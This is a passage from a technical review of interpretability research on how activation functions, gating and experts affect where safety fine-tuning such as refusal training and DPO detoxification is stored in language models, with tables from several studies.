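| Softplus | 36 | 123 | 5 |
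| Sigmoid | 34 | 99 | 4 |
| ReLU | 32 | 182 | 5 |

The softplus, sigmoid and ReLU models differ from the GELU model in their attention blocks as well as their activation functions. Their attention blocks squash the values they collect into the range from 0 to 1. These three models can be compared fairly with each other, but comparing them with the GELU model can't show whether replacing GELU alone makes a model's behaviour several times more localized.

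Two publicly released models of nearly equal size, OPT-125M with ReLU and the original GPT-2 with GELU, offer a rough check because both have ordinary attention. Oskin found that 31 components carried 90 percent of a typical prediction in OPT, compared with 81 in GPT-2. The number of components whose removal changed the prediction was 6 in OPT and 12 in GPT-2. When contributions were traced back through earlier layers, the counts were 700 and 984. The ReLU model again has fewer direct contributors, but the fourfold difference in traced-back counts mostly disappears. The two models also had different training data, so this check can't settle how much of the difference is due to the activation function.

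### Changing one neuron

Fine-tuning can alter a neuron that the model already uses or recruit one that it hardly uses. Oskin made both kinds of change by hand and found that the activation functions that made one easier made the other harder.

For a neuron already in use, the edit added a token's direction to the neuron's value vector, much as a gradient step would. Editing GELU neurons raised the token's score by at most 3.3 to 3.9, and stronger edits only did more damage elsewhere. Editing sigmoid and softplus neurons raised the score by as much as 6.3 to 9.3 and, in most runs, disturbed other positions less. Oskin's explanation is that an edit to a value vector acts wherever the neuron fires, so it works best if the neuron fires for a single well-defined set of inputs.

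The other edit added a new association by setting a spare neuron's read weights to detect one token and its value vector to promote another. The edit counted as successful if the promoted token entered the model's top ten predictions where the first token occurred and did not become more likely elsewhere, and if loss on other text rose by less than 10 percent. The next table gives the success rates for the edit alone and with two repairs.

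| Activation function | Edit alone | With a threshold in the neuron | With a correction in other neurons | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 25% | 75% | 32% | 67% |
| Softplus | 0% | 1% | 9% | 27% |
| Sigmoid | 1% | 4% | 6% | 33% |
| ReLU | 1% | 8% | 16% | 36% |

A sigmoid neuron fails because its output is never zero. At an input of zero it outputs 0.5, so it adds half its value vector at every position, even where the token it should detect is absent. Without a repair, the promoted token's rank improved about twelvefold across the rest of the text, compared with 3 percent in the GELU model. The threshold lowers the neuron's input so that weak matches hardly activate it. But a sigmoid or softplus output is always positive, so the neuron still promotes the token somewhat at every position, and other neurons in the layer have to cancel this. Oskin subtracted the unwanted constant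 from those neurons' value vectors. These models have no bias terms, which could have absorbed it.

ReLU neurons can output exactly zero, but they still failed the test, for a different reason. Their outputs were about a ninth as large as those of GELU neurons, so they needed a correspondingly stronger edit, which did more damage. GELU benefits from its small negative outputs, which slightly lower the promoted token's score in other contexts, as the test allows.

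Refusal is also a conditional association, since it should appear after harmful requests without changing other answers. If gradient descent stored a refusal in a spare neuron of a never-silent layer, it would probably have to adjust many other neurons to preserve ordinary answers. Comparing weights would then show widespread changes, even though one neuron detected the harmful request. It is unknown whether training works this way, because Oskin made these edits by hand and gradient descent could find different ones.

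### Gates and experts

Oskin's models have no standard gated layers, a serious gap because most current models use SwiGLU. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) compared plain and gated MLPs, and mixtures of four experts built from each kind. They trained one-layer transformers on three tasks: adding 7 to a three-digit number, adding two numbers modulo 113, and counting how often each token occurs in a sequence. They matched the number of MLP parameters across the four designs to within 2 percent and trained each design five times per task.

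To test how much each network relied on its MLP, the researchers set the MLP's output to zero after training and measured the remaining accuracy. For modular addition, they also computed a concentration score for individual neurons. Networks solve this task using neurons whose activations rise and fall periodically as the sum of the two numbers increases. The concentration score is the share of a neuron's variation at its strongest frequency. The last column gives the same score for the direction along which the neurons jointly vary most.

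| MLP design | Accuracy without the MLP, adding 7 | Accuracy without the MLP, modulo 113 | Concentration in single neurons | Concentration in the main shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.9% | 1.3% | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Gated | 9.7% | 1.4% | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Plain experts | 44.3% | 7.5% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Gated experts | 41.7% | 2.6% | 0.16 | 0.46 |

Gating halved the concentration in single neurons, but the directions shared across neurons were at least as orderly in the gated network as in the plain one. Ten of these directions accounted for essentially all the variation among the gated network's 340 neurons, and a simple linear classifier could still read the answer from the full set of activations. An auditor would therefore see little by inspecting neurons one at a time but would find the computation by looking for shared directions. The plain networks varied around their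 average, and one of the five runs scored only 0.09.

The multiplication itself causes the drop in concentration. In one gated network, concentration was 0.36 for the gate reading, 0.37 for the up reading and 0.22 for their product. Replacing GELU with SiLU in the gate changed almost nothing. Single neurons scored 0.17 with either function, and accuracy without the MLP differed by at most 2.7 percentage points in every design. For these tasks, having a gate mattered far more than which smooth function it used. Smithline and Mascioli did not test ReLU gates.

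Experts had a different effect, moving computation out of the MLP layer and into attention. On the add-7 task, the expert model kept 44 percent accuracy without its MLP, compared with 12 percent for the plain model and about 10 percent for guessing random digits. A plain model with an MLP as narrow as one expert kept 23.7 percent, so limited capacity per token explains about a third of the gap. Experts with a random, frozen router kept 49.1 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the result with a trained router. The rest of the effect therefore comes from dividing tokens among separate experts, even when the router hasn't learned how to divide them.

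The experts were large enough for the task, since they learned add-7 perfectly when Smithline and Mascioli froze the attention block at random values. Either attention or the MLP could do the task, but models trained with a restricted MLP relied more on attention. Sending each token to two of the four experts reduced the accuracy that remained without the MLP from 44.3 to 18.7 percent. On the counting task, which needs both attention and the MLP, no design kept much accuracy without its MLP.

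If large mixture-of-experts models behave similarly, some of their safety behaviour may be in the attention layers before fine-tuning begins, and searching only the experts would miss it. The size of any such shift is hard to guess. Current models activate several experts per token, which weakened the effect in the small models, but those experts are often fewer than one in four of the total. The authors do not claim that the figures carry over to large language models.

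### Specialized neurons on clustered data

A study of simpler networks gives a more favourable picture of gating. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons to predict a number from synthetic inputs. The inputs came in clusters, and in each cluster $c$, one direction $\mu_c$ marked membership and another, $v_c$, determined the answer. The network received no cluster labels, so it had to identify each input's cluster and apply that cluster's rule.

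The researchers scored each neuron in two ways. The specialization score measures how closely its read weights $w$ lie in the plane of a single cluster's two directions:

$$S = \max_c \frac{\sqrt{(w\cdot\mu_c)^2 + (w\cdot v_c)^2}}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The score is 1 if the neuron reads nothing outside that plane, and the study counts a neuron as specialized if it scores at least 0.9. The test is stricter for gated neurons than for plain ones, because both sets of a gated neuron's read weights must align with the same cluster. The monosemanticity score measures behaviour instead of weights. It is the neuron's average squared activation on its own cluster, divided by the sum of these averages over all clusters. A neuron that fires only on its own cluster scores 1, and one that fires equally on 25 clusters scores 0.04.

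With 25 clusters at right angles to one another, the results were:

| Activation | Active neurons | Specialized, share of active | Mean monosemanticity of specialized neurons | Specialized neurons scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.65 | 65.7% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.44 | 45.7% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.95 | 95.6% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.67 | 71.8% |

A neuron counts as "active" here if it belongs to the smallest set accounting for 99.9 percent of total importance over the whole dataset, regardless of how many neurons fire on one input. The percentages can mislead because the number of active neurons varies so much. ReLU has the lowest share of specialized neurons but the largest number, about 610, compared with 335 for GELU, 180 for ReGLU and 144 for SwiGLU. About 400 of the ReLU neurons are both specialized and above 0.5 on monosemanticity, or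 16 per cluster if they are spread evenly. SwiGLU has about 103, or four per cluster. An auditor would therefore have fewer neurons to examine for each cluster in the SwiGLU network, and someone trying to disable one cluster's rule would have fewer to remove.

Abedsoltan and colleagues repeated the measurement with 50 clusters whose directions overlapped, and again with three answer directions per cluster instead of one. The next table shows the percentage of active neurons that pass both tests, calculated from the reported averages.

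| Activation | 25 clusters | 50 overlapping clusters | 50 clusters, three directions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10% | 22% | 24% |
| GELU | 36% | 49% | 56% |
| ReGLU | 42% | 75% | 95% |
| SwiGLU | 41% | 27% | 36% |

ReGLU ranked first in all three settings. SwiGLU ranked above GELU in one and below it in the other two. In both 50-cluster settings, nearly all specialized neurons with ReLU or ReGLU fired mainly on their own cluster, while GELU and SwiGLU neurons were more active on other clusters. This fits the shapes of the functions, since ReLU can output exactly zero on the wrong cluster, while a smooth function leaves some activity.

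So gating hid the structure of single neurons in one study, while the other found its most exclusive neurons in a gated network. The type of task can explain much of this. On clustered data, if the gate and the up reading both prefer the same cluster, their product is large only when both respond, so multiplying them makes the neuron more selective. In modular addition the two readings are waves, and multiplying waves of different frequencies $f$ and $g$ produces two new ones:

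$$\cos(fs)\cos(gs) = \tfrac12\cos\big((f-g)s\big) + \tfrac12\cos\big((f+g)s\big).$$

Even if each reading had a perfect concentration of 1, the product would have 0.5.

The gate's activation function also matters. ReGLU produced the most exclusive neurons, but Smithline and Mascioli tested only smooth gates. The two studies' results for SwiGLU are fairly similar. Results also depend on the measure. On Smithline and Mascioli's counting task, 93 percent of gated neurons responded selectively to particular tokens, compared with 33 percent of plain ones. They measured this at the first projection, before the multiplication that blurred the neurons in modular addition.

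Recognizing a harmful request is probably more like the clustered task than like modular addition. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* that harmful prompts tend to cluster in the activations of safety-tuned models. If the tasks are alike, gated neurons might specialize in harmful requests, and ReLU gates might keep those neurons less active on other inputs. But the synthetic clusters were well separated by design, and a harmful request may differ from a harmless one by only a few words.

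### Learning after the data change

In safety fine-tuning, a trained network learns from data unlike most of what it has seen. Lillo and Cheney (2025) report in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* that activation functions that perform equally well in ordinary training can differ when a network has to learn from new data. They trained a four-layer image network with each of eleven activation functions on the same 100 classes of pictures, either all together or a few classes at a time.

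| Activation function | Accuracy, all classes together | Accuracy, classes in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 72.1% | 24.4% |
| Leaky ReLU | 72.0% | 28.6% |
| Randomized leaky ReLU | 73.7% | 33.0% |
| SiLU | 73.2% | 24.4% |
| GELU | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| Sigmoid | 58.8% | 25.5% |

The leaky versions of ReLU give negative inputs a small constant slope instead of zero, and the randomized version draws that slope at random during training. In joint training, the first five functions are within two points of one another. In sequential training, they spread over twelve points, and GELU falls below even the sigmoid, which was far behind in joint training. A developer who compared these functions only in ordinary training would miss this difference.

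Lillo and Cheney attribute much of the difference to the slope for negative inputs. Leaky functions did best with an average slope between about 0.6 and 0.9. As the slope approached zero, about 45 percent of neurons became inactive, and accuracy fell. Lillo and Cheney also disturbed the networks by temporarily scaling all inputs to the activation function, and counted how often neurons stuck on a flat part of the curve became responsive again. Networks with functions that flatten on both sides failed to recover in about half of the runs, compared with about 13 percent for networks with leaky functions.

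SiLU only matched ReLU in this experiment, and GELU did worse, even though SiLU and GELU still pass a little gradient to neurons with negative inputs, which might be expected to make learning easier. A low accuracy score could mean that a network learned new classes poorly or that it forgot old ones. The difference matters for safety, because acquiring refusals and keeping them through later training are separate concerns. The experiment also used small image networks and many successive changes of data, so it is only weak evidence about a language model that goes through a few long stages of fine-tuning.

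### The cost in model quality

Choosing an activation function to make safety behaviour easier to inspect might mean accepting a worse model. Oskin's ReLU models had about 10 percent higher perplexity than the others. On the LAMBADA test, they correctly predicted the last word of a passage 21 to 22 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 27 percent for GELU models. Sigmoid and softplus caused little or no loss in performance.

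ReLU does not always hurt performance this much. A 10 percent difference in perplexity is about 0.1 in log-perplexity, whereas Shazeer's plain ReLU and GELU models differed by only 0.002, and Cetin and colleagues found that ReLU gates did not lower benchmark scores. Oskin's squashed attention values can't fully explain the larger gap, since the sigmoid and softplus models had them too, but they may do more harm when combined with ReLU.

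The best large-scale comparison of squared ReLU and SwiGLU comes from Loshchilov and Ginsburg, who trained pairs of mixture-of-experts models with up to 30 billion parameters. The two models in each pair had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. SwiGLU had the lower loss at every size. Its advantage in training loss was 0.42 percent at 1 billion parameters and 0.99 percent at 30 billion, and on held-out text it was 0.38 and 0.82 percent. Because loss falls so slowly with extra training, Loshchilov and Ginsburg equate the largest difference with a 20 to 25 percent speed-up of pretraining. After allowing for SwiGLU's slower execution, they put its net advantage at 15 to 20 percent and recommend it for their normalized models.

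That is a considerable loss in performance in exchange for exact zeros. NVIDIA accepted a similar tradeoff by using squared ReLU in Nemotron 3, though the gap may differ there because its standard models lack the normalization used in this experiment. Squared ReLU also lacks a separate gate. A ReLU gate (ReGLU) provides both gating and exact zeros, and may reduce performance much less. In Shazeer's test, ReGLU's log-perplexity was only 0.009 higher than SwiGLU's. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) tested a gated layer that uses masks to save weights, and found the ReLU version slightly weaker than the GELU and SiLU versions in small models, but comparable to an ordinary SwiGLU on average accuracy. Together with the clustered-data results, these findings make ReGLU a more attractive candidate than squared ReLU for a model that developers want to inspect, although the evidence on its performance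 comes from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given matched models with different activation functions the same safety fine-tuning and then located the resulting change. The matched comparisons described above examine only readability, hand-made edits or general performance, and studies of safety fine-tuning usually don't vary the architecture. For example, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports that safety fine-tuning pushes the activations of unsafe prompts into directions that the original activations barely used, and does so more strongly in deeper layers. Safe prompts show no similar trend. Comparing models with different activation functions could show whether this pattern depends on the nonlinearity.

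The closest evidence on safety comes from changing the activations after training. Zhang and colleagues found that approximating the activations of ten safety-tuned models weakened their refusals before it reduced their general usefulness. Refusals can therefore be more sensitive than other abilities to the exact values that neurons produce. But every model had learned its refusals with its original activation function, so the result does not show where refusals would have been stored if the models had been trained with a different one.

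Researchers could run the missing experiment with less compute by converting existing models to ReLU instead of pretraining new ones from scratch. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed that models recover their performance quickly after a switch to ReLU. *Turbo Sparse* (2024) reports activation sparsity of 40 percent for Llama-2-7B and 67 percent for a ReLU-converted version. Researchers could fine-tune such a pair on the same refusal data, with the same optimizer and number of steps, and compare the changes in weights and activations and the effects of ablation. The unconverted model would first need the same extra training that the conversion required. Even then, the comparison might understate the effect of pretraining with ReLU, because the converted model's neurons formed mostly under the old activation function.

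Fine-tuning a third model on the same amount of harmless data would help separate the changes caused by the refusals from those caused by any further training. The experiment would also need several runs of each model. In Oskin's GELU models, which differed only in random starting weights and data order, the number of components carrying 90 percent of a prediction ranged from 45 to 107. With only one model of each kind, a difference that large could be due to chance.

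## Comparisons of models before and after preference training

Researchers can compare a model's weights and activations before and after preference training to see how learning a real safety behaviour changed the network. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the activation function, because the models studied also differ from one another in size, pretraining data and tuning recipe. One of the comparisons led to the idea that GELU's small negative outputs spread the change over thousands of neurons.

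### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 GELU neurons each. To find toxicity in the original model, they first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction in the residual stream. It separated toxic from harmless comments with 94 percent accuracy. Some neurons had value vectors close to the probe's direction, and these vectors promoted swear words and insults. To test whether such vectors affected the model's output, Lee and colleagues subtracted one of them from the residual stream at the last layer. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1.

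The DPO dataset had 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's default output, and the rejected one was its output when a separate method steered the model towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

Preference training hardly changed the weights. Every part of the tuned model, including the value vectors of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its original. Those neurons could still promote toxic words, but they had become less active because the residual stream reaching them had shifted in a consistent direction. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset.

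They traced part of this offset to the value vectors of earlier layers. If DPO changes neuron $i$'s value vector by $\Delta v_i$ and its activation $a_i$ stays the same, the layer's output changes by

$$\sum_i a_i\, \Delta v_i .$$

When they compared directions, most of the $\Delta v_i$ in the layers just before a strongly toxic neuron pointed the opposite way from the offset. Their explanation has four steps:

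1. Most neurons are inactive on any given token. Under GELU, an inactive neuron usually has a slightly negative activation instead of zero.
2. DPO moves the value vectors of these neurons a tiny distance in the direction opposite to the offset.
3. The negative activation multiplies this movement and reverses it, so each neuron adds a little to the offset.
4. These contributions accumulate over many neurons and layers, until the residual stream no longer lies where the toxic neurons' read weights respond strongly.

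The individual changes can be very small. To take arbitrary numbers, suppose 60,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and each value vector moves by 0.001 against the offset. Each neuron then contributes 0.0001 in the direction of the offset, for a total of 6. A single neuron with an activation of 1 would need its value vector to move by 6 to have the same effect.

The gradient formulas predict the reversal in the second step, because when an activation is negative, the value vector moves opposite to the output change that training needs. Fine-tuning a GELU layer for any purpose should produce the same pattern. A ReLU layer would not show it, because its inactive neurons output exactly zero.

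Because of the reversal, an auditor who looked only at how the value vectors changed would see most of them move towards toxicity and might wrongly conclude that DPO had made the model worse.

The evidence for the account is a match between directions, which does not establish how much of the offset comes from inactive neurons and how much from attention, whose weights also changed slightly. A more direct test would be to restore the original value vectors of the inactive neurons in the tuned model and measure how much toxicity returns. Lee and colleagues did establish that DPO left the underlying capability in place, since altering a few neurons was enough to reverse its effect.

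### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues used the same training pairs on GPT-2 medium and three larger models with gated MLPs: Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which use SwiGLU, and Gemma-2-2B, which uses GEGLU. They wanted to know how much of the drop in toxicity came from the toxic neurons becoming less active. In each original model, they took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe and set their activations to their post-DPO averages. This activation patching reproduced 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5 percent in Mistral, 3.1 percent in Llama and 2.5 percent in Gemma.

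To find the rest of the effect, the researchers calculated how much every neuron wrote along the toxicity probe's direction before and after DPO. Between 52 and 58 percent of neurons wrote less along it after training, and the others wrote more. DPO's effect is thus the difference between two large totals that mostly cancel out.

Yang and colleagues then sorted the neurons that wrote less toxicity into four groups, based on whether each neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its average activation before DPO was positive or negative. The last two columns give each group's share of these neurons.

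| Group | Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change after DPO | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive | towards toxicity | positive | falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Toxic, negative | towards toxicity | negative | falls further | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Anti-toxic, positive | away from toxicity | positive | rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Anti-toxic, negative | away from toxicity | negative | rises | 50.9% | 25.5% |

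In the anti-toxic, negative group, the value vectors point away from toxicity but the activations are negative, so each neuron added a little toxicity before DPO. Raising the activation towards zero removes some of it. Each group's definition determines whether its activations rose or fell, because the value vectors barely changed and the groups contain only neurons that added less toxicity after DPO.

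Yang and colleagues patched the groups into the original models one after another. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

| Intervention | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patch 256 toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
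| Patch toxic, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Add anti-toxic, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Add toxic, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| Add anti-toxic, positive | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

Patching all four groups reproduced from 85 percent of DPO's effect in Llama to 121 percent in GPT-2. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the patch leaves out the neurons that wrote more toxicity after DPO. When Yang and colleagues patched only those neurons, toxicity rose in every model, to between 0.54 and 0.85.

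These results don't contradict the offset. After DPO, a neuron's output differs from its original output by

$$(a_i + \Delta a_i)(v_i + \Delta v_i) - a_i v_i = a_i\,\Delta v_i + \Delta a_i\, v_i + \Delta a_i\,\Delta v_i .$$

Lee and colleagues examined the first term, in which a value vector changes. Patching keeps the original value vectors, so it tests only the second term, in which the activation changes. An offset that begins in the value vectors of early layers would alter the inputs of all later neurons and so produce the widespread activation changes that Yang and colleagues found. The results of Yang and colleagues still count against the idea that the offset works mainly by making a few toxic neurons less active. They locate the behaviour in the network's activity but don't show which weights caused the activation changes, so they don't establish where training stored it.

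The way the groups were selected is also a problem. Across neurons, the size of the activation change had almost no correlation with how closely the value vector matched the probe, at most 0.004 in any model. Yang and colleagues describe the changes as largely random. If so, applying only the helpful changes would probably reduce toxicity after almost any fine-tuning. Repeating the procedure on a model fine-tuned with harmless text would show how much of the effect is specific to DPO. Without that control, the patching shows that small changes across half the network are enough to match DPO, but it doesn't show that DPO favored changes that reduce toxicity.

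Yang and colleagues also changed activations directly, without training the models. They adjusted activations by 1 percent in the 55 percent of neurons that best matched the probe, lowering toxic contributions and raising anti-toxic ones. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals slightly less well. Small, widespread changes can therefore reduce toxicity in both plain and gated networks.

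The neuron groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions to represent toxicity in GPT-2 medium, about three quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. A neuron's group could then depend on the kind of toxic language. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) likewise treats toxicity as a subspace with several directions.

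### Whether smooth activation functions cause the spread

Yang and colleagues attribute some of the spread to smooth activation functions, whose small negative outputs let many weakly active neurons each contribute a little. GPT-2 medium fits this explanation well, since 87 percent of its neurons had negative activations on average over the test prompts. Patching the toxic, positive group reproduced 41 percent of DPO's effect, and adding the anti-toxic, negative group raised this to 98 percent. Neurons that are usually slightly below zero therefore accounted for much of the effect.

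The three gated models differ, with negative activations making up 49.96 percent of the total in Llama, 49.94 percent in Gemma and 50.03 percent in Mistral. Yang and colleagues again attribute these shares to the shape of GELU and SiLU, but the gated formula suggests another cause. The up reading can be positive or negative, and if it is negative about half the time, about half of the activations will be negative even when every gate value is positive. The same would hold for the non-zero activations of a network with ReLU gates.

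The share of neurons with negative average activations should be close to one half for a more basic reason, whatever function the gate uses. Flipping the signs of a neuron's up weights and value vector together, as Gerstner and Schütze described, reverses the sign of its activation but leaves its output unchanged, and nothing in ordinary training favors one version over the other.

Yang and colleagues do not make this argument, but it leads to a prediction that can be tested against their figures. The same flip turns a toxic, positive neuron into an anti-toxic, negative one, and a toxic, negative neuron into an anti-toxic, positive one, so in gated models the two groups in each pair should be the same size.

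| Model | Toxic, positive | Anti-toxic, negative | Toxic, negative | Anti-toxic, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (plain) | 6.9% | 50.9% | 39.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (gated) | 25.4% | 25.5% | 24.4% | 24.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B (gated) | 28.8% | 28.6% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Mistral-7B (gated) | 29.7% | 29.8% | 20.3% | 20.2% |

The paired groups differ by at most 0.2 percentage points in all three gated models, but by 36 points or more in GPT-2, which has no up reading to flip. The four groups in a gated model are therefore effectively two: neurons that wrote towards toxicity and now do so less, and neurons that wrote away from it and now do so more. Chance differences in the starting weights determine whether a neuron counts as "toxic, positive" or "anti-toxic, negative".

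In Mistral, patching the toxic, positive neurons had almost no effect, and adding the anti-toxic, negative ones then lowered toxicity from 0.502 to 0.307. If the two groups are random halves of one population, patching the second alone should have about as little effect as patching the first. The large drop would then come from changing both halves together, not from a stronger effect of the second, and the effects of individual neurons would not simply add up.

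Smooth gates may still contribute to the spread, but the sign of a neuron's activation can't show whether they do. ReLU gates would silence only the neurons whose gates are nearly closed. Researchers could therefore record each gate's value in the models that Yang and colleagues tuned, and add up the toxicity changes separately for positive (open) and negative (nearly closed) values. If nearly all of the change came through open gates, switching to ReLU gates would probably leave the behaviour just as widespread.

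The test would have to measure activations token by token. Yang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over about 24,000 tokens, 20 generated for each of 1,199 prompts. A ReLU neuron that fired on only a few of these tokens would still have a non-zero average, which could change after DPO. Their method might therefore find changes across most neurons of a ReLU model too.

### Whether the drift penalty causes it

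Both research groups suggest another cause, DPO's penalty for drifting from the original model. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the penalty discourages large changes to any weight, so training makes many tiny ones. They contrast their result with the 2023 experiments of Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on synthetic tasks without such a penalty mostly changed late layers.

However, because the penalty compares only output probabilities, it doesn't inherently favor many small weight changes over one large change with the same effect on outputs. A new neuron that fired only on toxic prompts would hardly alter ordinary text and would incur little penalty. Gradient descent can spread a change across many weights even without a penalty, as the gradient formulas show.

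Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, tested whether the penalty affects how many weights change. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a common reinforcement learning method, once with the penalty and gradient clipping and once without either. The share of weights that stayed the same was 69.8 percent with both and 68.8 percent without them. In a released Llama-3 model trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model, 86.5 percent of the weights stayed the same, comparable to 81.4 percent in a Llama-3.1 model of the same size trained with ordinary DPO.

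The training data made a much larger difference. DPO left about 81 percent of the weights unchanged when the model had already learned from similar data, but only about 7 percent when it had not. Supervised training on the model's own answers left about 90 percent unchanged. This may help explain the tiny weight changes in GPT-2. Lee and colleagues used GPT-2's own continuations as the preferred answers, so the model needed little change to produce them. They also used a very low learning rate, 0.000001.

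These figures weaken the drift-penalty explanation but do not rule it out. Mukherjee and colleagues counted individual weights and treated changes smaller than 0.00001 as zero. A neuron in these models has thousands of weights, so an update that changed only 30 percent of weights could still alter every neuron. The penalty might also affect how widely a safety behaviour spreads across neurons without affecting how many weights change, and the experiment did not measure that spread.

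The optimizer is a third possible cause. Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used RMSProp, which makes weight updates more equal in size. In the comparison of optimizers on mathematics problems, RMSProp changed far more weights than gradient descent with momentum. GELU's small negative activations give inactive neurons a gradient, and RMSProp enlarges the resulting step, so the two effects could reinforce each other.

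Yang and colleagues' comparison of four models can't separate these explanations, because GPT-2 differs from the others in its activation function, its lack of gates and its size. They also used an extra drift penalty and tuned its weight for each model, with values from 0.02 to 0.1. A controlled experiment would start with matched models and change one factor at a time. The next table shows how the spread should respond under each explanation if it were the main cause.

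| Change to the experiment | If smooth activations are the cause | If the penalty is the cause | If the optimizer is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace GELU with ReLU | narrower | same | same |
| Remove the drift penalty | same | narrower | same |
| Replace RMSProp with plain gradient descent | same | same | narrower |

Every run would have to reach the same toxicity score, because a model that has learned more may also have changed more. Researchers could then measure how widely the changes are spread by finding the smallest number of neurons whose original weights, when restored, undo most of the improvement. Removing the penalty would require a method without a reference model, such as SimPO. In DPO, the penalty's strength, $\beta$, multiplies the whole expression inside the loss, so setting it to zero would leave nothing to train on. If the causes interact, as GELU and RMSProp may,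 the experiment would also have to change two factors at once.

### Weight changes that respond to unsafe inputs

Both Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues studied how a change is spread across neurons. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* instead examines which inputs the weight change acts on and which directions it adds to the layer's output. Most of its experiments use a small transformer with about 3 million parameters, six layers and GELU neurons.

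The model learned an artificial language in which each input combines tasks with the text they apply to. Whether an input is unsafe depends on the combination, much as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe inputs with a null token, which stands for a refusal. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which trains the model on the wanted answer while raising the loss on the unwanted one.

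The study's main result concerns the left null space of the MLP weights. The left null space of a matrix $W$ is the set of output directions that $W$ cannot produce. For example, if a matrix turns the pair $(x, y)$ into $(x, y, 0)$, its left null space is the third axis, because no input can make the third coordinate nonzero. If fine-tuning changes the matrix so that it writes to the third coordinate, the new matrix can mark an input in a way that the old one could not.

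Write $W$ for an MLP layer's first matrix, which holds the read weights, before safety training, and $\Delta W$ for the change that safety training makes. Two findings fit together:

- The outputs of $\Delta W$ lie mostly in the left null space of $W$. For the inputs on which it acts, the change produces patterns across the neurons that the original weights could not produce.
- Unsafe inputs activate $\Delta W$ much more than safe ones do, and its effect on safe inputs is close to zero.

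The changes made by DPO together separate unsafe inputs from safe ones inside the network. After DPO, a single direction accounted for about 62 percent of the variation among unsafe inputs in the last layer, compared with 12 percent among safe inputs. Some neurons also specialized in unsafe inputs. The change was therefore concentrated in a few directions, but it could still be spread over many neurons, because thousands of neurons can each contribute a little to the same direction.

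The researchers tested the role of $\Delta W$ by adding scaled versions of it to the supervised model. Adding more of $\Delta W$ than training had produced made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are inputs that disguise an unsafe request, and hardly affected its answers to safe inputs. However, successful jailbreaks activated $\Delta W$ about as weakly as safe inputs did.

High values in the null-space measurement need to be compared with a baseline. The small model's first matrix maps 192 inputs to 768 neuron inputs, so its left null space covers at least 576 of the 768 output dimensions. A random unit vector would have a component of length about $\sqrt{576/768} \approx 0.87$ in that space, so a change can lie mostly there without having anything to do with safety. The study provides a suitable baseline for the small model, which is further training on ordinary instructions.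 That training produced changes with clearly smaller components in the left null space.

Of the three training methods, only DPO includes a drift penalty in its objective. All three produced the same kind of change, though the effects were stronger with DPO and unlearning than with supervised training. Safety training therefore does not need a drift penalty to make a small change that acts mainly on unsafe inputs. The study did not count the neurons involved, so whether the penalty affects their number remains open.

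The researchers found similar patterns in Llama models, but the evidence is weaker, partly because the developer had not released a version of Llama-2 7B with only instruction training. The researchers instead subtracted the pretrained model's weights from those of the finished chat model, so the difference reflects both instruction training and safety training, as they acknowledge.

Second, the null-space measurement in Llama lacks a comparison like the one in the small model. Each MLP layer in Llama-2 7B has 4,096 inputs and 11,008 neurons. Even a random change to a read-weight matrix of this shape would have a component of about 0.79 in the left null space. The study also counts directions that the matrix produces very weakly as part of this space, which raises the expected value further.

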